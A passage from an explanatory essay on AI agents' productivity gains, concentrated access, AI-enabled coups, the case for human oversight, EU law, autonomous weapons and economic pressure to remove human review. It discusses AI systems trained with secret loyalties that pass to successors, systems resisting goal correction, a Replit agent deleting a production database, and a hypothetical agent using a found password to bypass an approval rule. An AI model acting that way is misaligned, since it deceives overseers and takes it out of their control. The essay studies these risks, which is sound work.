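However, these data cannot rule out hundredfold gains for a few people. A success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and the data include no comparison with the same people working without AI. Anthropic also excluded sessions that other software starts automatically, which is how someone would probably run hundreds of agents. The results still count against the idea that ordinary use of agents already rewards only the very best.

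OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports a much bigger gap, but in use of AI rather than output. Workers at the 95th percentile of use sent six times as many messages to ChatGPT as the median worker, and 17 times as many about coding. A worker may send many messages because the answers keep being wrong, or send few because a single good instruction can keep an agent busy all afternoon.

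### What happened to work at Anthropic

Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 the agents that employees direct interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Engineers' code commits (saved batches of changes to a project) rose fivefold in six months. Each salesperson closed more deals, and the company processed more contracts.

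A growing company with rapidly improving models might have seen some of this anyway. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a detailed Chinese account of the research, explains how the team tried to isolate the effect of the agents. They compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet, allowing for fixed differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Commits rose quickly after adoption. Within 90 days, engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code at a similar rate to code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the project.

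This is good evidence that agents raised output as the company measures it. But the fivefold figure did not come from that comparison. An engineer may also start using agents just as a project that needs many small changes begins. If fivefold were the true multiplier, people would still be doing up to a fifth of the old work. The gains also spread across engineers, lawyers and sales staff, which looks more like Amodei's version of the future than Miessler's.

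Human attention is the scarce resource in this company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person, so even an instantaneous agent would have finished those sessions only 1.25 times as fast. But a waiting agent is not necessarily a problem. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

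Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the text. Much of it is working notes that nobody needs to see, but the engineers' output clearly depends on leaving most of it unread, because reading every word would take more time than the agents saved.

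Instead, employees keep track of their agents by writing standing instructions, setting up dashboards and having agents review one another's work. Such "meta-work" rose from 10 percent of their interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. One engineer complained to the researchers that agents' requests for trivial help sound as urgent as those for real emergencies. Managing agents counts toward *h*, so a multiplier can stop growing even while the agents keep getting faster.

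Hiring at Anthropic has moved in the direction Miessler predicts. Junior staff fell from 27 percent of technical hires in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and from 21 to 14 percent of the technical workforce. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Yet the company tripled in size in a year, so it may well employ more junior engineers than before. Hochstein worries that an industry that stops training junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones.

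Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that outside researchers have questioned the motives and framing of this work, which came out shortly before a possible stock-market listing. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits when customers believe that agents multiply output. It is also an unusual employer, because it has early access to its own models and its staff know them well.

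Elsewhere, companies seem to be hiring less rather than dismissing all but their best workers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on 66 interviews across 58 companies that use Claude, and found few layoffs but reduced hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles. Leigh finds the wider evidence on young workers mixed. American payroll data show possible signs of a hiring slowdown in jobs exposed to AI, but studies from Denmark and Australia offer little evidence that AI is responsible.

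### Reports of tenfold and hundredfold gains

The largest multipliers appear in executives' accounts. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, writes that in almost every company that has adopted AI aggressively, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than they were a year ago. They quickly finish projects that kept dozens of people busy for months. But Mollick sees no company-wide boom. The teams have instead caused political infighting, partly because current AI tools are built for one person at a time and do little to help thousands of people work together.

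The missing boom is weak evidence against the executives' claims. If ten people in a company of 10,000 each produced a hundred times as much useful work, total output would rise by only about 10 percent. But the executives may be exaggerating, or measuring something other than useful work. According to Mollick, these teams encroach on the work of the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments. Some of their speed may therefore come from skipping approvals and meetings, and other departments may have to do part of the work later.

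It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up even a handful of people. METR (2026) estimated how much time coding agents saved seven of its technical staff, using a language model to judge how long each task would have taken without AI. METR could check the model against only 34 known times, and it warned that the result probably overstates the real saving. People also misjudge their own gains. In a randomised experiment with tools from early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they expected it to speed them up. Those tools are now far out of date. But by 2026, so many programmers refused to work without AI that researchers could no longer recruit a representative sample, according to *全球只有5000人能用上最强AI，卡帕西：80亿人正被加速甩开* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

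There is reasonable evidence that coding agents raise output, and some evidence that knowledgeable people get more from them. A hundredfold gain for a small elite is still a forecast supported by anecdotes. It could come true quickly, because the human share of the work can fall with each new model.

### Skill, access and ownership

Miessler's top tenth owe their position to skill, but other people may gain an advantage from access to better systems. In October 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that about 5,000 people could use the most advanced internal systems, and that about 20 million used frontier models intensively for work such as programming and mathematics. He thought one or two billion used free chatbots occasionally and some six billion had almost no contact with language models. These are one person's rough figures, which 爱范儿 reports from a social media post. Still,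 if most people have no way to join the top group, talent cannot explain who belongs to it.

Anthropic limited access to its strongest model, Mythos, to a small number of trusted organisations, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026). Cohen's *Don't go quietly into the AI night* (2026) uses the word "clergy" for the people who build such systems and decide what everyone else may use. Cohen, who runs a company that makes software for AI agents, would prefer AI to increase what everybody can do.

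People who rent the AI behind their multiplier can also lose access to it. Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's Fable model went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks under American export controls. Wilmers and colleagues imagine one-person companies whose founders direct swarms of agents and earn billions. Such a founder would control the agents from day to day, but the provider could raise its prices or cut off access, and a government could order the provider to cut off access. Futurism criticises Miessler for ignoring who will own and control the models. Leigh argues that a handful of providers could charge the whole economy for access, so that much of the gain goes to the owners of capital rather than to skilled workers.

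Wilmers and colleagues suggest that technology companies give their workers shares, so that employees benefit when agents do more of the work. This would spread the income, but it would not by itself give workers a say in what the agents do, because founders and large investors can keep the voting rights.

### Taking power without other people's help

If 5,000 people directed every important AI system, humans would be in charge, but most people who want human control do not want that. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, examines the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a state.

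The argument starts from the fact that no ruler can govern or fight alone. An army needs soldiers, a government needs officials and an economy needs workers, and enough of them can stop a seizure of power by refusing to help. In August 1991, for example, a coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in Moscow collapsed within days, after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need to persuade, pay or frighten so many people, and this unplanned safeguard would disappear.

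Davidson and colleagues see several ways for this to happen. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey that person alone. Someone with access to the training process could also give a system a secret loyalty. The system would appear to serve its institution while working for one person, and if it helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few people could have sole use of systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

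Large multipliers could matter even before AI systems become more capable than human experts. Suppose a plot needs 10,000 willing people and AI makes each of them ten times as effective. The plotters now need only 1,000, and they can choose the most loyal. Unlike a gradual loss of human influence in general, this would leave the people who seized control holding it.

One objection is that these risks are remote, because language models cannot seize buildings and armies and ministries adopt technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow change apply here, and slow adoption would give courts and parliaments time to react. This is reassuring about a sudden coup by a company, which would first have to acquire physical force. It offers less reassurance about an elected leader who already commands the army and the civil service. Such a leader can decide how fast they adopt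 AI and whom the new systems obey, and may dismantle checks on power one at a time without a battle.

Critics can also point out that rival companies, opposition parties, judges and foreign governments would use AI too, and might detect a plot or resist it more effectively. That holds only while their systems are about as good as the plotter's. The argument that AI could enable a coup depends heavily on exclusive access, so the size of one group's lead matters more than how capable AI is overall.

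More hopefully, developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse orders that would help anyone seize power illegally. If that worked, an AI workforce might be harder to corrupt than a human one, since nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. Davidson and colleagues recommend such rules, along with checks by independent experts for hidden loyalties in models. But whoever controls an AI system's training may be able to remove its objections, whereas a human soldier's conscience does not depend on the commander's goodwill. The rules therefore protect the public only if no single person can change them in secret.

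Giving everyone the strongest systems would end exclusive access, but it would also let criminals use them to attack computer networks or develop weapons. Davidson and colleagues propose instead that developers share dangerous capabilities with several independent bodies. A legislature's investigators could then examine a government's AI systems with tools as good as the government's own.

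## The case for keeping people in charge whether or not they are needed

Many people would want a judge to decide on parole even if a program predicted reoffending better. Legitimacy, accountability and dignity are reasons to keep a person in charge of even a very accurate system. The possibility of undetected mistakes is another reason, since people may need to correct a system's goals and nobody has yet proved that highly capable systems are safe.

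### Five reasons and their best objections

The argument from legitimacy starts from the idea that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may be right about what her neighbour should eat, but that does not entitle her to control his diet. In a democracy, the right to rule comes from procedures in which citizens take part, so an AI system does not have authority over people merely because it decides well.

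Voters already let central banks set interest rates, and a parliament could hand parole decisions to a program in the same way. This is a good objection to the idea that a person must make each decision. Legitimacy seems to require only that people grant the power and can take it back, so it rules out a handover that nobody could reverse.

Accountability requires someone to answer for a decision after it is made. The state owes a prisoner an explanation from someone who will face consequences if the decision was wrong. A program can generate an explanation, but nobody can dismiss or punish it in a way that matters to it. Microsoft has called accountability the bedrock of its ethical principles for AI, meaning that people oversee the machines and that those who design and operate them answer to everyone else.

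However, the law often holds organisations responsible without finding a guilty individual. A manufacturer may have to pay when a boiler explodes even if no employee was careless, and a prisoner could sue the prison service. Money may be enough after a boiler explosion, but for a prisoner it is a poorer substitute for an explanation from the person who took away their freedom. Even so, a named official adds accountability only if she had real control over the decision.

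Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson connect dignity to equality in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be liable to judgment, and a program, unlike a judge, could never be put on trial. This argument applies however accurate the program is, which is also its weakness. Suppose that among 1,000 prisoners who would never reoffend, judges would keep 200 in prison and the program only 120. Keeping the judges would leave 80 more people in prison, and those people might gladly accept a less dignified procedure. A compromise would be to let the program grant parole by itself but require a judge to confirm every refusal, so that a person still decides whenever the state harms someone.

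People need to be able to correct a system's goals because they rarely manage to write down exactly what they want, and they often discover the mistake only when the system carries out their instructions. Their values also change. A system that enforced the property laws of many countries in 1800 would have enforced slavery. A capable system with the wrong goal may have a reason to resist correction, since it would achieve less of that goal if people gave it a different one. The off-switch game is a mathematical model of this problem.

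But people who can correct an AI system's goals can also corrupt good ones. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe coup plotters who would use this power. If an AI system understood people's interests better than its operators did, the operators' corrections could also make it worse. This danger is a stronger reason to divide the power among several independent bodies than to give it up, because without it people could never undo a mistake in the original goals.

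The argument from caution is that nobody can yet verify that a highly capable system has the goals its developers intended. A bad handover could be permanent, whereas people can always hand over control later. Suppose that waiting *T* years lowers the probability of a permanent disaster from *p* to *q*. If each year of waiting costs *B* in lost benefits and the disaster would cost *L*, waiting is worthwhile when

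(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *T* × *B*.

For example, a ten-year delay that lowers the risk of a disaster from 5 percent to 1 percent is worthwhile if the harm from the disaster would be more than 250 times the benefit lost in each year of delay. A loss of human control that lasted for centuries could easily do that much harm.

Waiting could do irreversible harm, because about 60 million people die each year and more capable AI might find medicines that would save some of them. The formula also doesn't justify a delay that leaves the risk unchanged, perhaps because safety research stalls or another country goes ahead anyway. Unlike the argument from legitimacy, the argument from caution no longer applies once someone can show that the systems are safe.

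### Aguirre's proposal to close the gates

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, wants governments to bar AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by these three properties of autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks).

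Aguirre would ban only AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and thinks that those with two of the three need careful management. The systems outside the ban are "Tool AI". AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is highly capable but narrow. A bidding program for auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. An "oracle" could be general and highly intelligent if it only answered questions and took no action.

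Narayanan's two-out-of-three rule for agents looks similar, but it reflects how unreliable agents are now, so it may no longer be needed as they improve. Aguirre's concern would instead become more serious, because people would find the improved agents harder to understand, predict and stop.

Aguirre proposes four measures. Governments would require companies to measure and report the computation they use to train and run AI models. They would also cap both amounts, through law and through security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless, while developers of more limited systems would have some protection from it. Regulation would be tiered, and developers of the most dangerous systems would have to guarantee safety and controllability before building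 them. He considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same work, he explains what he means by meaningful human control. People should be closely involved in what a system does and should not delegate key decisions to it. Where a system acts autonomously, its developers should guarantee limits on what it can do. As in other safety-critical fields, a guarantee is a number for how likely something is to happen, with a reason to believe that number. The number matters because small risks add up. If a stop command failed once in a million uses and operators worldwide issued ten million a year, about ten would fail each year.

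Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can supply some of the guarantees. A developer would write a program and prove that it has a certain property, such as that a person can shut it down. Developers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI to help extend the method. But a proof would cover only the property that someone wrote down. A developer could prove that an off switch stops the program, but not that an operator will notice in time that she should use it.

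Aguirre's boundary will be hard to enforce. Autonomy, generality and intelligence all come in degrees, and he would allow developers to combine several limited components into a highly general and capable system if people could strictly control it. In 2025 he could still describe close human involvement as normal for most AI systems, but agents that work alone on day-long tasks have since come closer to the combination he would forbid.

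Caps on computation also weaken as developers learn to get the same results with less computation. Suppose a dangerous system needs ten times as much computation as the cap allows. If the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, the system would fit under the cap after about two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would restrict harmless systems too.

Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, while a rushed mistake could end everything. He also thinks many of the dangers would remain even if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, because a few companies or governments would command them. To counter this, he proposes publicly owned AI and personal AI assistants with a legal duty of loyalty to their users.

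### Microsoft's order of priorities

Microsoft is trying to build what Aguirre would forbid, or something close to it, while promising to keep it under control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's model-building division, Microsoft AI, describes extremely advanced systems that tend to specialise in particular domains and lack high degrees of autonomy (*Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, 2025). If Microsoft kept to this description, Aguirre might permit its systems. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that the company would accept less than maximum capability to keep humans in control.

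In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, and invited public comment. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

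In the billing job, the agent might need to delete some records, be unable to reach the programmer, and find an administrator's password in an old file. Using the password would let it finish on time. An agent that followed Microsoft's order of priorities would instead stop without deleting the records and report that it had failed. The customer would lose an afternoon, but the approval rule would still hold. If agents followed the rule only when it was convenient, people would lose control whenever their control conflicted with the agent's task.

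The ranking does not ensure that the people in control use their power well. For example, a manager with proper authority could stop an agent that was about to report a fraud. The ranking also does not determine how much autonomy is too much, since a model can obey every stop command and still work for days without anyone watching.

Writing the code does not ensure that models will follow it. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models, but that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027. The company can test whether a trained model stops when ordered to, but the model may not behave the same way in every real situation. Microsoft can also rewrite the code if obedience becomes too expensive.

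Microsoft's AI code of conduct covers only Microsoft's own models, not models from other developers that it hosts (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). A business that rents another developer's model through Microsoft therefore cannot rely on the code.

According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026), Microsoft's draft predicts that superintelligent systems will surpass people at most tasks in the next decade and calls controlling them "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". Aguirre would answer that a company that does not yet know how to control such systems should not build them.

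Another objection, raised in a LessWrong discussion of Suleyman's essay, *towards humanist superintelligence*, is that "humans matter more than AI" could become an excuse for ignoring how people treat digital minds. If some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, permanent human control would need a stronger defence. Temporary caution would still be needed, because a system with interests might also have dangerous goals.

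### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, and safety components of some products. If a software company sells a bank a program that scores loan applicants, the company is the "provider" under the Act and the bank is the "deployer". The provider must do most of the work that Article 14 requires.

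| Part of Article 14 | What the law requires | How it could apply to the loan program |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. | Loan officers get a screen that shows each score and flags unusual ones. |
| Paragraph 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse. | The officers look for scores that discriminate against women. |
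| Paragraph 3 | The measures match the risk, the autonomy and the setting. The provider builds them in, specifies them for the deployer to carry out, or both. | The provider adds a way to hold a decision and tells the bank to review borderline cases. |
| Paragraph 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for faults. | They know that scores are less reliable for recent immigrants. |
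| Paragraph 4(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias. | Training shows them cases in which colleagues accepted wrong scores. |
| Paragraph 4(c) | They can interpret the output correctly. | They can see which facts lowered a score. |
| Paragraph 4(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. | An officer approves a loan despite a low score. |
| Paragraph 4(e) | They can intervene or bring the system to a safe halt. | An officer stops a batch of refusals before the letters go out. |
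| Paragraph 5 | For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. | This does not apply to loans. It could apply to cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. |

Paragraph 5 has a large exception, which lets European or national lawmakers lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, someone can lose their liberty because of a false match.

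The bank's main duties are in Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. Either company could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

These rules cover much of what Gaube and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. But paragraph 4 says "enabled", which means the provider has to make it possible for loan officers to catch errors. No clause sets a share of errors that they must catch. A regulator could find that the bank had trained its officers and given them an override button, even if they almost never used it when they should have.

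No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. High-risk uses such as credit scoring were due to come under it in August 2026, and AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most systems on the market before the relevant date will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, though the rules for public authorities' systems are stricter.

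An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already protects the loan applicant. Since 2018, Article 22 has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

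Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to the person affected by a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act sets requirements for how companies design and supply a product. The AI Act applies even if a loan officer makes every final decision, but Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the program's refusals without reviewing them. Guidance from European data protection authorities makes this harder, because it counts human involvement only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

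SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued before the EU's Court of Justice that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In 2023 the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Adding a human at the end of a process therefore does not always take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Whether a duty to oversee protects anyone

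Ben Green thinks laws of this kind overestimate what people can do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, others require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green argues that experiments on automation bias and related problems give little reason to think people can provide the oversight these policies call for.

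He also argues that the policies can do harm, because a government can justify using an algorithm it should not use by pointing to the official who has the last word. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider secret risk scores at sentencing, partly because the score would not determine the sentence. The court required written warnings about the scores' limits but had no evidence that judges could correct for those limits.

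Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm was appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight worked. The public could then review that case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Human review can also harm the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public attention focused on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had left them with little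 practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

In a similar but later case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. American crash investigators found that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her correctly, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The driver had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job that required someone to stay alert for hours in case the software failed. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, while the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

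The AI Act recognises that people tend to over-rely on machines. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier ask whether writing this tendency into law will help. The Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of it, but much of the cause may lie in the deployer's workplace. If a bank expects an officer to clear 200 applications a day, a warning from the software's provider will make little difference. The duty is also hard to enforce, because when an officer accepts a wrong score, a court may be unable to tell automation bias from reasonable trust in a program that is usually right.

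Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should require only awareness when it could regulate the risk itself. They suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers should be responsible for the result. The requirements could then improve without a new law, but standards bodies would decide much of what the duty requires.

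Defenders of the Act can reply that awareness is only one of its requirements for oversight. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a button that nobody has time to press arguably does not allow that. The duty also lets a court ask, after a wrongful refusal, whom the bank assigned, what training they had and whether they were free to disagree. That could move blame from the loan officer to the people who designed her job.

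In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux had already proposed a way to keep oversight without trusting overseers too much. He accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and borrows safeguards from democratic theory. Overseers would serve for limited periods, often decide collectively, and have to justify their decisions, which others could challenge in court. Like Green's proposal, this relies on institutions to make up for the weaknesses of individuals.

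Green's criticism is convincing when a government uses human review to justify allowing a risky tool. It is weaker against a dignity-based right to a human decision, because that right never depended on people making fewer errors. But a legislature that wants the right for the sake of dignity should say so, and should not count the human decision as a safety measure.

### Meaningful human control over weapons

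The arguments matter most when the decision is whether to kill. Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Since about 2013, campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" over them, but governments have never agreed on what that phrase means.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out what the phrase would mean in practice. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits on the kinds of target, the duration and area of an attack, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time. These rules could permit a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, even though nobody approves each shot, but they would ban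 a drone that searches a city for men carrying rifles, because it targets people.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a more philosophical test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Humans have meaningful control only if the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. On this view, a soldier who presses a button without understanding what the weapon will do has no meaningful control.

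The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers, because they feel neither fear nor a desire for revenge. If he is right, insisting on human control could lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of a ban can answer that no person should die by a machine's decision, but protecting dignity in this way can mean accepting worse outcomes, as it does in the parole case. They can also argue that commanders can be held accountable for unlawful killings and machines cannot. That argument works only if the commander has time to judge. An officer with three seconds to veto each of forty targets is a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for decisions they had little chance to control.

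In November 2026, governments tried to turn the principle into law at a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution, which Løvold (2026) treats as evidence of broad support for controls in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. A group of seven countries had called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. During the conference, the ICRC urged states in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve meaningful human control.

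The agreement that followed on 21 November was weaker. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

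The states instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward after more than a decade of talks, while the ICRC regretted that the group had no clear mandate for binding rules. The experts can use the time to agree on what meaningful human control requires of a commander. But if the consensus rule still applies when they finish, a single government could keep their text voluntary.

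## The case that people will leave the loop

People may stop checking AI systems even where they think they should continue. Checks take time and money, so a company or army that drops them can pull ahead of a rival that keeps them. Some who expect this look forward to an economy that no longer needs human labour, while others fear that people would lose their influence over that economy.

### Why agents displace tools

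In 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made this forecast as an objection to a proposed safety measure. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI could work in "tool mode". A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool shows its answer to a person, as a map program lists routes, while the agent carries the action out. If developers built only tools, a person would have to take every action and could refuse the dangerous ones.

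Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic reason this arrangement would not last. By Amdahl's law, if a trading program spends half of each decision waiting for a person, faster software can at most double its speed. As the software improves, a firm gains so much by removing the person that it will accept somewhat worse decisions from an automatic system. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 because its staff could not work out in time what its software was doing.

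Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools. A tool that predicts which chemicals will make useful drugs learns from whatever data people give it. An agent could order the experiment that would teach it most, look up what it did not know and spend longer on the hard cases. It could also do everything a tool does by only giving advice, so Gwern concludes that an agent can always match a tool and will often beat it.

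Gwern acknowledges that this conclusion assumes the agent has learned when not to act. The Replit agent that deleted a production database had not learned this, and a tool could only have recommended the deletion. Still, the forecast has held up well. Programmers who once copied suggestions from a chatbot now give agents a day's work, though they have kept some approval rules, as in the billing job. Gwern expects law and the fear of rare disasters to slow the change from tools to agents, but not to end the pressure for it.

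### The argument for welcoming full automation

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, are much more cheerful. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

They support this with the history of invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. When Spanish soldiers reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, currency, tax officials and a standing army, although the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. If technologies appear whenever they become possible and useful, a company that refuses to build autonomous agents only leaves the work to another company.

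Barnett and colleagues think autonomous agents will be far more useful than tools that assist people. A vacuum cleaner helps a janitor work faster but still needs someone in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They extend this argument to almost every job and expect full automation to be good, because fully automated research could produce cures that lengthen billions of lives. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

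Luke Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, rejects this determinism in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Barnett and colleagues anticipated this objection. They say societies give up a technology only when they have a good substitute. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so those spread despite efforts to stop them.

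Nuclear weapons are a poor example for Barnett and colleagues' purpose. Only nine countries have them, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Countries can therefore adopt a powerful technology and still keep a person in the loop at the most dangerous step. Barnett and colleagues also concede that people can delay a technology, and a delay may be well worth having if researchers use it to make the technology safer.

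### When a review stops paying

A company does not need to believe in full automation to stop checking its AI systems. Suppose an insurer uses one to settle claims, and an employee reviews each decision before it goes out. The review pays when

error rate × detection rate × harm per error > cost of the review.

If the system gets 1 percent of claims wrong, the reviewer catches half the errors, and each error does $1,000 of harm, a review prevents $5 of harm on average. If a better system gets only 0.1 percent wrong, the same review prevents 50 cents of harm. The right-hand column of the table shows what the insurer saves if its customers bear four fifths of the harm.

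| Error rate | Harm a review prevents | Insurer's own saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.4 percent | $2.00 | $0.40 |
| 0.1 percent | $0.50 | $0.10 |

If each review costs $2, including the delay, an insurer that paid for all the harm would keep reviewing until the error rate fell to 0.4 percent, and then it could reasonably stop. An insurer that paid for only a fifth of the harm would drop the review even at a 1 percent error rate, although each review would save people $5 on average. Laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause can therefore keep worthwhile reviews in place without mandating them.

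Competition adds to the pressure. An insurer with ten million claims a year would save $20 million by ending the reviews, and could use the money to cut its prices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that give AI systems more control, perhaps until they can no longer compete.

A company using the formula can also stop reviewing too early, because the average harm may hide rare disasters. If one error in a thousand costs $5 million, the average harm per error is about $6,000. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a review then prevents $3 of harm and is again worth its cost. But a company that has never seen such an error will probably leave it out of the calculation.

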